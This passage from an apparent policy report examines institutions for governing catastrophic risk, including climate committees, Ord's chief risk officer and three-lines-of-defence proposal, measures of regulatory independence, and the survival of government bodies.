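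The July 2025 update had already marked recommendations as closed when the government had not fully followed them. The inquiry wanted the prime minister or deputy prime minister to chair the ministers' committee on resilience, but the government gave the job to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster and closed the recommendation. It also cited its annual statement to close the recommendation on reports to Parliament, although the inquiry had asked for a cost-benefit analysis of accepting each risk or acting on it.

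People who lost relatives in the pandemic have set up a stricter record of their own. In September 2026, Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Why we’ve launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* counted 36 recommendations from the inquiry's first three reports and rated 11 as on track, 13 as making moderate progress, 6 as making little progress and 6 as rejected. The group campaigns for the reforms, so its ratings aren't neutral, but they include a category for rejected recommendations. The group also has a reason to keep tracking for years, because by its count governments fully implemented only one in five of the more than 1,400 recommendations made by about 30 inquiries into British healthcare scandals over three decades.

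In November 2026 the Welsh Government announced its own review of whether Wales has become better able to respond to a pandemic or other national emergency, led by Daniel Wincott, a professor at Cardiff University, with a panel of experts. The Welsh Government's *Independent Wales Covid-19 Review to ensure lessons have been learned* describes its focus as health and adult social care. This is useful for hospitals and care homes, but it is a single review of part of the system in one of the four nations, whereas the inquiry called for a permanent assessment of all four.

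### The record of the UK Climate Change Committee

Britain has had an independent commission for another long-term danger, climate change, since 2008. The Climate Change Act of that year created the Climate Change Committee, a board of experts that many countries have copied. The committee recommends a limit on the country's greenhouse gas emissions for each five-year period, roughly twelve years before the period starts. Ministers who choose a different limit must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress by the end of June each year, and the government must respond by 15 October.

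Governments of both main parties followed the committee's recommendations when they set the first six limits, and British emissions have fallen by about half since 1990. The committee can't take credit for all of that fall, since power stations had begun to switch from coal to gas long before it existed, and European rules and carbon prices also reduced emissions.

*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) examined how British MPs used the committee's work in debates and found that politicians from different parties relied on it for information. This is good evidence that an expert body can shape an argument between politicians who disagree. It is weaker evidence that such a body affects policy, because an MP who already wants faster action will quote a committee that recommends it.

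Courts have given the law more force than the committee could have alone. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting the emissions limits were unlawful. Campaigners could bring these cases because the act commits the government to numerical limits, and a judge can assess whether ministers had good grounds for thinking their policies would meet them.

The statute has protected the committee less well against neglect. Its chair, the former Conservative minister John Gummer, left in June 2023, and the government took about two years to appoint a permanent successor. The committee kept publishing its reports under an acting chair, so the vacancy did much less damage than when the White House left its pandemic office without a director. Nearly every MP who voted on the act in 2008 supported it, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch,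 promised to repeal it. A new government with a majority could repeal it within months, although it would have to defend the decision in Parliament.

The committee's second job, assessing how well Britain is preparing for floods, heat and the other effects of a warmer climate, is closer to what a body for extreme risks would do. The law sets no numerical target for this, and ministers have taken it much less seriously. In 2025 the committee told Parliament that the country's preparations were inadequate, and it could not rate the delivery of any objective as good.

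The same experts, under the same act, have thus had much more success where there is a numerical target. The comparison is imperfect, because cutting emissions has produced industries, such as offshore wind, that lobby for further cuts, while flood defences and cooler hospitals have fewer organised supporters. Still, it suggests that good advice and regular reports may not achieve much for preparedness on their own.

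### New Zealand's Climate Change Commission

New Zealand copied the British model when it set up its Climate Change Commission in 2019, and tried to make appointments less partisan. A nominating committee suggests candidates, and the minister must consult the other parties in Parliament before recommending anyone to the Governor-General.

The Commission also assesses national climate risks, a task that Britain gives to the government. New Zealand's law requires an assessment at least every six years. The Ministry for the Environment wrote the first one, in 2020, and the Commission wrote the *2026 National climate change risk assessment* (2026). The assessment identifies the most significant risks to the country's economy, society, environment and ecology, and considers how severe they are and where they call for coordinated action. A short report on priorities accompanies it, and a separate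 volume summarises the method. The government must then produce an adaptation plan, due in 2028.

This is probably the closest working example of independent experts setting priorities among very different national risks. It shows that a commission can compare damage to roads with damage to health and publish the result, instead of leaving each department to argue for its own risk. But all the risks in the assessment have one cause, so the commission can start from the same projections of temperature and rainfall, whereas nobody has a common model for nuclear war and engineered viruses.

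The government has been less willing to follow the Commission's advice on emissions. In December 2024 the Commission recommended that New Zealand cut methane from farming and waste by at least 35 to 47 per cent by 2050, instead of the existing target of 24 to 47 per cent. In October 2025 the government announced it would lower the target to 14 to 24 per cent. The following month it said it would also end the Commission's role in advising on the plans for meeting emissions limits.

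Rejecting the methane advice was a legitimate choice, since elected ministers had to weigh the cost to farmers. Narrowing the Commission's job is more worrying for anyone who wants to copy the model. A government that dislikes being told its plans fall short can keep the commission but remove its duty to advise on them. This attracts less attention than abolition, and a governing majority faces few obstacles in New Zealand's single-chamber Parliament. The law still helped somewhat, because ministers had to announce the change rather than simply stop asking for the advice.

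### Writing a law without a target

A climate commission can measure emissions every year and tell ministers within a few years that they are missing their targets. A commission for extreme risks has nothing comparable to measure. Twenty years would most likely pass without a nuclear winter whether the government had prepared well or done nothing. Parliament could set a maximum annual probability of catastrophe, but no one could tell whether the government was meeting it.

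The commission would have to write duties that somebody can check, like several in the Covid inquiry's other recommendations. The inquiry said governments should hold a pandemic exercise at least every three years, and should publish a report within three months of any emergency exercise and an action plan within six. The British government replied that reports on its largest exercises may take up to 12 months. It scheduled a big pandemic exercise, Pegasus, to finish in November 2025, so the report would have been due by February 2026 on the inquiry's timetable and by November 2026 on the government's. A commission could publish a list of such dates every year without estimating how likely a pandemic is.

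However, agencies can meet deadlines with poor plans. In 2018 New Zealand's influenza plan was recent and had been practised, but agencies had not carried out the lessons of the exercise, and a good virologist might have asked why the plan covered only influenza. The commission would therefore need the freedom to judge the content of plans, though a minister could dispute those judgements more easily than a finding that an emissions target had been missed.

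Parliament could also require some minimum capabilities, such as enough stored food or fuel to last a given number of weeks. A commission could monitor these numbers and a court could understand them. Choosing them would be a political decision about cost, and a large stockpile might do little against the disaster that happens. But reserves help in several kinds of disaster, so Parliament wouldn't have to predict which will come first.

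Covering the necessary expertise is harder for catastrophic risk than for climate change. A board of eight can cover climate change reasonably well because its members work on connected parts of one subject, but eight people could not judge pandemic plans, nuclear fallout and the safety of advanced AI to the same standard. The British panels offer a sensible solution if they answer to someone other than the Cabinet Office. A small permanent commission could choose which plan to examine, appoint the specialists and publish what they found. It could then compare the panels' findings and go back to the departments a year later, when the specialists had returned to their own jobs.

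## A chief risk officer with separate owners and auditors of risk

An outside commission could review a pandemic plan every few years, but someone inside government would still have to make the health department improve it between reviews. Banks have a similar problem with loans. The staff who make loans know most about the customers, but they may earn bonuses for lending more. Many banks therefore separate the people who take risks from those who oversee them and those who audit both, an arrangement called the three lines of defence.

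The lending department, the first line, decides who gets a mortgage and answers for the losses. The second line is a risk department under a chief risk officer. It might forbid loans above 90 per cent of a house's value, check that lenders keep to the limit and challenge them when they want an exception. Internal auditors, the third line, check a sample of loans for breaches of the limit and see whether the risk department noticed them.

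A bank's chief risk officer often reports both to the chief executive and to the chair of the board's risk committee, who is usually independent of management. In *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, Ord (2021) argued that much of the officer's authority comes from this double reporting line, because a chief executive can't easily suppress a warning that the board has also received.

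### Ord's plan for Britain

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford University, proposed a government version. Departments would still manage their own risks, but with eight new units, each with two to six civil servants. Five would cover artificial intelligence, biological threats, extreme climate change, defence and cyber security, and the electricity grid. The other three would promote research, improve the government's methods for managing extreme risks, and work with other countries.

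A chief risk officer would sit above the units and have overall responsibility for risk management across government. The officer would have the power to assign a risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for it. A National Extreme Risk Institute, legally independent of the government, would audit the system and advise the officer.

Each part is meant to address a different problem. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, mostly from AI and engineered pandemics, and thinks departments need more expertise in both. Research by Hilton and Caroline Baylon, which Ord reproduces, reported that Britain had no set process for making sure that departments' plans were adequate, and the officer would fill that gap. The institute would give a second opinion from people who don't work for ministers.

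The three lines would cost £4.12m a year. In *Three lines of defence*, an earlier version sent to the House of Lords committee on extreme risks, Ord allots £2.08m to the units, £999,000 to the central office and its 11 staff, and £1.02m to the institute and its 13 staff. (These figures add up to £4.10m, not £4.12m.) A further £4.14m would let the head of the office pay for initial improvements, bringing the total to £8.26m. Ord describes the £4.14m in one place as money for initial changes and in another as an annual sum.

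The scheme would cost very little relative to the size of the problem. The UK Health Security Agency's figures imply an expected loss from pandemics of at least £19bn a year, so the whole scheme would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by one part in 2,300. But the £4.12m covers only staff and offices. Some of the research grants and computing power that the units would promote need separate funding, and large stocks of vaccines or spare transformers would cost far more than the improvement fund could pay. Most of the spending would come later, if the officer succeeded in making departments prepare.

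The staffing also looks thin in places. The AI unit would have a head and two coordinators, one for the central office and one for the rest of the department, so nobody's main job would be technical work. The biological unit is better designed, with six people, two of them assigned to specific projects such as DNA screening.

Ord's lines overlap more than their name suggests. The plan counts the unit for managing extreme risks among the owners, but the unit would also reform the national risk assessment, which is a job for an overseer. The central office would ideally be both an extension of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, then part of the Cabinet Office, and a public body outside any department, which would be hard to achieve. The institute would send its recommendations to the chief risk officer, whose work it was supposed to audit. Ord partly makes up for this by having the head of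 the institute chair an oversight committee to which the officer would report.

### A leak from a laboratory

Suppose a British laboratory is studying an altered virus for which there is no vaccine or routine test, and nobody has a plan for its escape. CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a statement by Ord and two colleagues, counts accidental leaks among the dangers that could be worse than a natural pandemic. Under Ord's proposal, three groups could notice that no plan exists.

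| | How they would notice | What they could do | What they couldn't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological security unit, in the health department | The pandemic plan assumes a disease arriving from abroad, with some warning | Draft a plan and ask the department for money | Change procedures in a laboratory that belongs to someone else |
| Chief risk officer | A check of scenarios against plans shows that no department has one for a leak | Assign the risk to a minister, demand a plan and reject a poor one | Write the plan, because the office has no virologists |
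| National Extreme Risk Institute | Its specialists read the plans and question the laboratory | Report that the plan is missing and that the officer missed it too | Order anyone to act |

The officer's power to assign the risk would probably matter most. The health department might see escapes as a problem for safety inspectors, while the inspectors saw outbreaks as a problem for the health department. Both would be partly right, and nobody would write the plan until someone told one minister to do it.

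The institute would matter more once a plan existed. It might find that a plan written by the department and approved by the officer relied on a test that would take three months to develop. An officer without specialist staff could easily miss that. CSER defends the lack of specialists by comparing the officer to a conductor, who doesn't have to play the solos.

Under Ord's version, if the officer ignored the institute, it could only turn to the oversight committee or seek publicity. James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wanted a stronger final step. In evidence recorded in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *UK Resilience* (2023), he used the example of a new pathogen and said that the outside experts should answer to Parliament.

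A leak in Britain shows why risks should have separate owners and auditors. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in Surrey, where a publicly funded institute and a private vaccine company both worked with it. Investigators thought it had probably got out through faulty drains, and the two organisations had disagreed about who should pay for repairs. The environment department licensed the site and was also a major customer of the institute, so it had reasons both to enforce the rules and to keep the work going. The government later moved inspections to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator.

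### Experts in every department and nobody above them

A government could create only the eight units, for about half the cost of all three lines. This would put expertise in the departments that hold the information. It would also make the work harder to abolish all at once, although each department could quietly close its own unit.

If the biological unit asked for £10m for diagnostic tests and the electricity unit asked for £10m for spare transformers, neither could credibly rank its own request against the other's, and nobody above them would have the job of comparing the two.

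The finance ministry would still have to divide up the money, so the budget would imply a ranking of the risks. But that ranking would come out of separate negotiations with each department, and a skilful negotiator with a small risk could get more money than a weak one with a large risk. Toby Harris, a Labour peer who chaired the National Preparedness Commission, gave the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy the example of flood defences. The risk register listed roughly £5bn of spending on them, and Harris had no idea how ministers had arrived at the figure or how it related to their spending on other risks.

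MPs had made the same point more generally in a report covered by Civil Service World's *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role*. They found that nobody in government was responsible for forming an overall view of risks to the whole system or making sure every department was ready for them.

Ord's own plan shows why someone needs to be responsible for such comparisons. By Ord's estimates, which are explicitly rough and personal, AI is three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe this century. Yet the plan gives the AI unit half as many staff as the biological one. This may well have been right in 2021, when there were more practical steps to take on biosecurity than on AI. But someone has to argue for that allocation and someone has to consider the objections, and with eight separate units nobody would be in a position to consider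 them.

A chief risk officer could do this, though the working paper doesn't explicitly list ranking among the officer's duties. The duties do include regular assessments of vulnerability, which would look at how strong existing defences are, how much of the threat comes from outside and how fast it would develop. The earlier version went further and put the head of the office, who in that version was a deputy national security adviser, in charge of the National Security Risk Assessment.

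### How others changed the model

The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning also wanted a government chief risk officer, but its *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) placed the officer at the head of a proposed Office for Preparedness and Resilience. The committee's chair, James Arbuthnot, explained in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) that a standing council of experts would challenge the office and give it strategic direction.

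The Institute for Government, a London think tank, keeps the three lines in *Managing extreme risks* but leaves out the chief risk officer. It proposes strengthening the existing Cabinet Office unit and making permanent secretaries, the top civil servants in each department, explicitly responsible for planning.

| | Ord | Lords committee | Institute for Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages risks | Departments, with eight new units | Departments | Departments, with permanent secretaries explicitly responsible for plans |
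| Who oversees them | Chief risk officer | Chief risk officer | A stronger Cabinet Office unit, with a committee of ministers to coordinate |
| Who audits | A separate institute | The chief risk officer's own office, with an expert council to challenge it | Possibly a new outside body |

The Lords committee's main change was to combine oversight with audit, so that the same office would set standards for resilience and audit the country against them. That is simpler and probably cheaper, but the people best placed to notice a flawed standard would be the ones who wrote it. An advisory council could help, though its part-time members would find it harder than a permanent staff to check whether the office had done its job.

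The Institute for Government's version would be easier to introduce because it relies on people already in post. Its weakness is that the Cabinet Office unit would assess permanent secretaries, who outrank almost everyone in the unit. To address this, the institute would give the unit explicit power to hold departments to account and put a powerful minister in charge of the committee.

In April 2022 the Government Actuary's Department, which provides actuaries to the rest of government, published *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* The paper distinguishes risks to the government's own work, such as a failed computer project, from risks to the country. Departments already managed the first kind through their finance staff, while the national register covered the second. A chief risk officer would mostly deal with risks to the country but would not manage any of them.

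This fits the Lords committee's version better than that of the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee, which wanted someone to "proactively manage the identification and resolution of system-wide concerns". An official who resolves concerns is doing some of the risk management. The Government Actuary's Department noted that the committees differed but thought they agreed on the essentials. It also listed questions that no officer could settle, including how much resilience people want and who should pay for it.

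### No chief risk officer so far

In a March 2022 response that the Covid-19 inquiry later published, the UK Government (2023) accepted many of the Lords committee's recommendations but did not create a chief risk officer. In its Resilience Framework of December 2022, it set up a Head of Resilience and a Resilience Directorate and promised that every risk would have a clear owner. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the UK Government’s National Resilience Framework* welcomed much of this but pointed out that the framework mentioned neither a chief risk officer nor the three lines.

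The think tank thought the Head of Resilience could grow into the role if given enough power and two reporting lines, one to the chair of the ministers' committee and one to the chair of an independent institute. According to Harris, the post did have two reporting lines, but they ran to a deputy national security adviser and to the Cabinet Office's head of strategy. Both worked inside government, so the Head of Resilience had the awkward task of serving two superiors without the protection that a bank's chief risk officer gets from the board.

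By February 2024, three people held parts of a chief risk officer's job: the Cabinet Office's resilience director, the director of its crisis unit, and the head of the government's risk profession, who belonged to the finance function. All three were witnesses when the Public Accounts Committee took evidence on extreme weather.

The government has made more progress on common standards. On 26 November 2026 it published the Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026), nearly eleven months later than promised. The document gives departments one baseline for assessing themselves at each stage of an emergency. Setting standards is part of an overseer's job, and the new expert panels are a partial third line. But the Cabinet Office also helps to lead on catastrophic risks, so for the worst of them it is both owner and overseer, roles that the three lines are meant to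 keep separate.

Better tools don't guarantee better decisions, either. The National Audit Office's *Risk management in government*, published a week earlier, found that most recent progress was in tools, frameworks and processes. Government bodies still varied a lot in how much they used these to make decisions and in how well they handled risks that crossed organisational boundaries.

Two days before that, a different Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, had revived the idea of a single official. Its *Are we ready?* recommends a Chief Resilience Officer with the rank of permanent secretary, working for a cabinet minister who has no other job. That rank is an improvement on the Head of Resilience's, because the officer would deal with permanent secretaries as an equal. However, the committee's summary concentrates on hostile states, cyberattacks and broken supply chains, so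 an officer with that brief might not spend much time on risks that could kill a tenth of humanity.

Several US federal agencies have chief risk officers, but each covers only the risks to their own agency, so the country has multiple second lines and no one to compare them.

### Why a bank may be a poor model

A bank has a single board that can decide how much the bank is prepared to lose and can express nearly every loss in money. A government has many ministers, each with their own legal duties, budget and supporters, and no agreed way to compare a death with a blackout. A bank's chief risk officer can often stop a loan, but a government official would need the prime minister's help to stop a minister's spending plan.

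Defenders can reply that separating the roles doesn't depend on profit. An overseer can see that a plan is missing without knowing what it would be worth. British departments, which don't make a profit, already use the three lines for their internal risks, on the Treasury's advice. This is a good argument for using the model to check plans but a weak one for using it to rank risks, because a chief risk officer would face the same disputes about values as any other central risk body.

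Banks' record with this model is a more damaging objection. HBOS, one of Britain's largest mortgage lenders, had a risk department and internal auditors but still needed a rescue in 2008. Paul Moore, its former head of regulatory risk, told MPs that the bank had dismissed him for warning that it was growing too fast, which HBOS disputed. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three lines of defence had given banks a false sense of security, and that risk staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in revenue.

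The usual answer is that such banks had the right structure but gave it too little real authority. Ord anticipates this by insisting that the officer be very senior and have strong, public support from politicians and the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service. Some evidence supports this view. The economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found in 2013 that American banks with stronger and more independent risk departments before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it. But careful banks may be more likely to build strong risk departments, so the departments may not explain all of the difference.

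If the model works only while powerful people support it, a chief risk officer is as vulnerable to their losing interest as a unit beside the prime minister. According to research that Ord reproduces, governments often tighten financial rules after a crisis and relax them before the next one. They could treat a chief risk officer the same way.

Senior civil servants have a different worry. Civil Service World's *perm secs push back at proposals for government chief risk officer* reports that Alex Chisholm, then the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, told MPs that the post could blur accountability and encourage permanent secretaries to shift responsibility to others. Chris Wormald, then permanent secretary at the health department, also questioned the idea. Civil Service World's *Government needs ‘fundamental culture change’ to risk management after Covid* said the Institute for Government's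 version appeared to support Chisholm's position.

The worry is reasonable, even though both officials ran departments that the new officer would have checked. Ord calls the officer "the single point of accountability" for managing extreme risks but leaves the risks themselves with departments, so the officer and a department could each blame the other for a failed plan. The defenders say the department would answer for the plan and the officer for the quality of the check. That division is clear in principle, but it would probably be easier to apply in a calm inquiry than in the first week of a disaster.

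However, undivided responsibility hadn't worked especially well before Covid-19. Everyone knew which department led on pandemics, and the government had identified them as a major risk, but the Institute for Government found that departments had failed to plan for economic support or for closing schools.

Suppose, for illustration, that a department working alone misses 30 per cent of the serious gaps in its plans. If it relaxes once others are checking, and each of the three lines misses 60 per cent, only about 22 per cent of gaps get past all three. The three lines would be worse than the department alone only if dilution made each of them miss more than about two-thirds of the gaps.

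That calculation optimistically assumes that the lines make mistakes independently. If all three took their scenarios from the same national risk assessment, they could all miss a disease that the assessment left out.

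## Independence from politics: how it is built and what it costs

A chief risk officer, a commissioner or a member of an expert board may have to tell ministers that a budget cut they favour would leave the country exposed. Whether that person speaks up depends partly on how ministers can retaliate. Formal independence is the protection the law provides, and actual independence is the protection a body has in practice.

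The law can specify who appoints the head of the body, how long the head serves and the grounds for removal. It can also guarantee a budget, let the body hire its own staff, define its mandate and allow it to publish without permission. Each rule protects against a different threat, and a government can usually work around any single one. It could limit the work of a commissioner with a secure seven-year term by halving the budget, or stop a body with the right to publish from covering nuclear war by removing the subject from its mandate.

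### How scholars score the law

Political scientists have mostly measured the independence of regulators, the agencies that supervise markets such as energy, medicines and finance. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, compared them across 17 countries and 7 sectors. The index scores each legal rule from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. For example, an agency scores 1 on reappointment if the law forbids reappointing its head, 0.5 if it allows one reappointment and 0 if it allows more.

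In these scores, the step from no reappointment to one counts as much as the step from one to several. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop estimated the steps and weights from data instead. They surveyed regulators around the world and analysed 175 of them using a method from exam marking. A good exam question separates strong students from weak ones. Similarly, a legal rule gets a high weight if agencies with many other protections usually have it and agencies with few usually don't.

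| Part of the law | Weak protection | Strong protection | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Ministers choose the head | Parliament chooses the head | Dropped |
| Fixed term for the head | None | Yes | 1.16 |
| Length of that term | Under 4 years | Over 6 years | 0.55 |
| Reappointment | More than once | Never | 1.06 |
| Removal | For many reasons | Never | 0.58 |
| Other government jobs | Head may hold them | Head may not | 1.52 |
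| Control of the budget | Ministers or parliament | The agency | 0.16 |
| Staffing | Ministers decide | The agency decides | 0.13 |
| Mandate | Shared with other bodies | Exclusive | Dropped |
| Right to publish | Not scored | Not scored | None |

The weights measure how well a rule indicates strong legal protection overall, not how much the rule itself protects a body. Budget rules get low weights because they are poor indicators of the rest of the law, but cutting a budget is still an effective way to weaken a body. The right to publish is not among the weighted rules. Its absence matters little for a regulator that can impose fines, but an adviser has hardly any other source of influence. A government designing a central risk body therefore shouldn't just copy the rules with the highest weights.

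Hanretty and Koop dropped appointment rules from their index of independence because those rules poorly predicted the law's other provisions on independence. Whether parliament or ministers choose an agency's head makes little difference when the ministers' party controls parliament, though earlier indices treated parliamentary appointment as safer. Letting each party pick some of the members can also produce a very partisan board. This weakens one argument for a parliamentary commissioner, although such an office has other protections. Hanretty and Koop also separated independence from the breadth of an agency's powers, because the number of powers an agency has does not determine whether it can use them freely.

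### Does the law make a difference in practice?

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, traced the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. They couldn't observe political pressure directly, so they inferred it from how often a new head took over within six months of a change of government and from the overall turnover of heads. At the Greek financial regulator, for example, only one of five changes of government brought a new head, but in that case, in 2004, the whole board left.

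After allowing for differences between countries, they found that regulators with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice. The effect was modest: moving from the weakest legal protection in the sample to the strongest would close a little under half of the gap in practical independence between the Greek financial regulator and its German counterpart. A typical difference in the rule of law, about as large as that between Spain and the United Kingdom, had more than twice the effect of a typical difference in legal protection. Regulators were also more independent in countries where more parties had to agree before the government could act. Britain and New Zealand do well on the rule of law, but a British government with a majority needs little agreement from others.

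The finding is more fragile than it appears. Before adjustment for other factors, legal protection and actual independence were almost uncorrelated (0.03), possibly because countries where politicians interfere more also write stronger protections into law. When Hanretty and Koop extended the six-month window to nine or twelve months, the effect of legal protection fell just short of even a loose threshold for statistical significance. And all 87 agencies were regulators, whereas a central risk body would mostly give advice. Ministers may interfere less with an adviser because they can ignore it.

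The individual cases may be more useful to a designer than the averages. Clear dismissals were rare. Governments more often waited for a term to end and declined to renew it, as Britain did in 2000 with the head of the Office of Fair Trading, after a whispering campaign. A single non-renewable term removes this threat and has almost no drawbacks. New Zealand's Auditor-General already has one, but its environment commissioner, the model for Boyd and Wilson's proposal, can be reappointed.

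A president can also weaken independent agencies without changing the laws that created them. In 2025 President Trump ordered them to align their priorities with the administration's and to let the White House review the costs and benefits of their rules. *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argued that this might improve decisions, because independent agencies had often lagged in economic analysis. AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* warned that such review also ties rules more closely to changing political priorities, which creates uncertainty even when the policies are sound. Central review of a risk ranking would involve a similar trade-off, because reviewers could tone down politically unwelcome estimates as well as correct careless ones.

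### Why a government might bind itself

Vaccine reserves cost money this year, and the benefit may come decades later, under a different government. A finance minister can sincerely support the reserve in January and still cut it in November, when money is short. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the plan that looked best in advance no longer looks best when it has to be paid for. A minister who expects to be tempted may want to act in advance to make the cut harder.

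Gilardi gives fear of losing power as a second motive. A government that expects its opponents to take over may protect its policies by giving them to an agency that the next government can't easily control. Hanretty and Koop add that ministers may like having someone else to blame.

These motives are probably weaker for extreme risks than for central banks, the usual example. If a government takes control of its central bank, investors may demand higher interest rates within days, so the government has an immediate reason to keep its promise of independence. Abandoning a plan for a volcanic winter does not raise a government's borrowing costs in this way.

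The best time to make the body independent may be just after a disaster. In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including officials in the British government, the US Congress and the United Nations. Several thought that better systems would come only after a disaster of some size. Ministers who have just lived through one care unusually strongly about prevention, and if they know that this concern will fade, they have a reason to bind themselves while it lasts.

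### Making an override costly

A government that bound itself completely to follow advice would have to do so even when the advice was absurdly expensive. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) analyses a compromise for central banks. The government appoints a banker who cares more about low inflation than it does, but keeps the power to dismiss the banker, though using that power would also harm the government. In ordinary times the banker can resist the government, but in an extreme shock the threat of dismissal forces the banker to give way.

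A simpler model in the same spirit works for prevention. Suppose a central risk body recommends a measure that costs C and is worth B to society. The government values it at only bB, where b is less than 1, because much of the benefit will come after the next election. Overriding the body costs the government k, which could include bad publicity, a published explanation and a difficult vote in Parliament. Cancelling the measure saves C but gives up bB, so the government overrides the body when:

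**C − bB > k**

Society would want to cancel the measure only if C is greater than B. The government overrides when C is greater than bB + k, so if k equals (1 − b)B, it will cancel the measure in exactly the cases where society would want it to.

Suppose a measure is worth 100 to society and 40 to the government, so b is 0.4. If overriding the body costs the government nothing, the government cancels the measure whenever the measure costs more than 40. The right cost of overriding, k, is 60. If the measure costs 70, the government would gain only 30 by cancelling it, which is less than 60, so the measure survives and society is 30 better off. If the measure costs 120, the government would gain 80 by cancelling it, which is more than 60, so it overrides the body and saves society 20.

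A law sets roughly the same procedure for every recommendation, but B varies between recommendations. The table keeps b at 0.4 and k at 60.

| Worth to society (B) | Right k | Government overrides if the cost exceeds | Resulting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 80 | Keeps measures costing 50 to 80 |
| 100 | 60 | 100 | None |
| 200 | 120 | 140 | Cancels measures costing 140 to 200 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 460 | Cancels measures costing 460 to 1,000 |

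A fixed k protects small measures too much and large ones too little, the opposite of what extreme risks require. It also suits only one kind of government. If a more far-sighted government with a b of 0.8 takes over, it will keep measures worth 100 even when they cost up to 140.

A legislature could require a written explanation for rejecting advice that would cost little to follow, and a parliamentary vote for rejecting advice about a possible catastrophe. But someone would have to decide which recommendations concerned a possible catastrophe, and the body would have an incentive to classify most of its own that way.

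Disagreement about B is harder to deal with. In the nuclear winter example, a tenfold fall in the assumed annual chance would cut both the benefit and the right k tenfold. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2002) studies a related problem, in which a central bank knows things about the economy that others don't. A strict rule guards against temptation but stops the bank from using what it knows. The model assumes that everyone agrees on what is good for society. With nuclear winter, people disagree about both the probability and the value of preventing it, so a minister who overrides the body may be short-sighted or right, and outsiders often can't tell which.

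A low number of overrides doesn't prove that the arrangement works, either. Suppose a measure is worth 200 and costs 150. With k at 60, the body can expect the government to override a recommendation to adopt it, so it may recommend a weaker version costing 130. The government accepts, and this counts as another recommendation followed, though only someone who saw the first draft would know how much the body had given up.

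### Which bodies last

The best evidence on whether legal protection helps government bodies survive comes from the United States. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) studied 423 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 250 had closed. Lewis counted mergers and major reorganisations as closures, and other agencies nearly always took over the work, so the figures measure the survival of organisations rather than policies.

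Agencies that Congress had protected from the president generally lasted longer. Lewis's estimates, converted into lifetimes, suggest that agencies created by statute lasted about 1.6 times as long as those created by executive action. A rule limiting how many members could come from one party roughly tripled an agency's lifetime, and freedom from the normal White House budget review roughly quadrupled it. Fixed terms lengthened it by about half, though the evidence for this was weaker.

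Other things being equal, commissions lasted only about half as long as agencies with a single head, so replacing one commissioner with a board may not by itself make a body last longer. A commission's protection comes from the rules about its members. By the same estimates, a commission with both fixed terms and party balance would last about two and a half times as long as a single-headed agency with neither.

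Lewis accounted for what each agency did and whether different parties controlled Congress and the presidency when it began. But Congress may give the strongest protection to agencies that already have powerful supporters, who might have kept them alive anyway. An agency can also survive without functioning, as the nearly empty White House pandemic office shows.

Carpenter and Lewis argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that politicians close an agency only after learning what it does, so the risk of closure doesn't simply fall as an agency ages. A new central risk body might have a quiet first few years and then face its first serious threat after publishing something that ministers dislike. Changes of power add to the risk. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), Lewis found that they are one of the main reasons American agencies close.

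Britain seems to be different. Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, followed 723 arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008, of which 420 closed. They expected governments to close bodies that their opponents had created, but found no such effect. One explanation they offer is that the bodies adjusted to each new government enough to protect themselves, which would mean that they survived changes of government partly by being less independent.

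The type of body mattered more. In any given year, regulators were about half as likely to close as bodies representing groups such as consumers, and bodies with executive functions were about half as likely to close as purely advisory ones. Expert bodies seemed somewhat safer than representative ones, but the evidence was weak. A central risk body that only gave expert advice would therefore be in one of the more vulnerable groups. Giving it a practical task that others rely on, such as certifying departments' emergency plans, might make it harder to close.

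Closure figures also leave out bodies that survive but lose part of their work. In 2010 British ministers considered abolishing the Food Standards Agency, but instead moved responsibility for food labelling and authenticity to their own departments. Some companies later sold horse meat as beef, and the National Audit Office linked the scandal to the changes.

### The commissioners of Israel and Hungary

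Israel and Hungary both created offices for future generations with unusually strong powers, and both lost them within about five years. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up its Commission for Future Generations in 2001. A special parliamentary committee chose the commissioner, and anyone who had been active in politics in the previous two years was ineligible. The commissioner covered 12 policy areas, could comment on bills and propose new ones, and, according to Jones and colleagues, had an effective veto over legislation. The notes to the law mentioned the dangers of genetic engineering and other new technologies.

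The Commission's first mandate lasted five years. When the commissioner's term ended in 2006, nobody appointed a successor. The official reason was money, but members of the Knesset also said that the Commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. Leaving the post empty was enough to close the Commission. A rule keeping the outgoing commissioner in office until a successor takes over would have made this harder, and it would help any of the designs that depend on one person.

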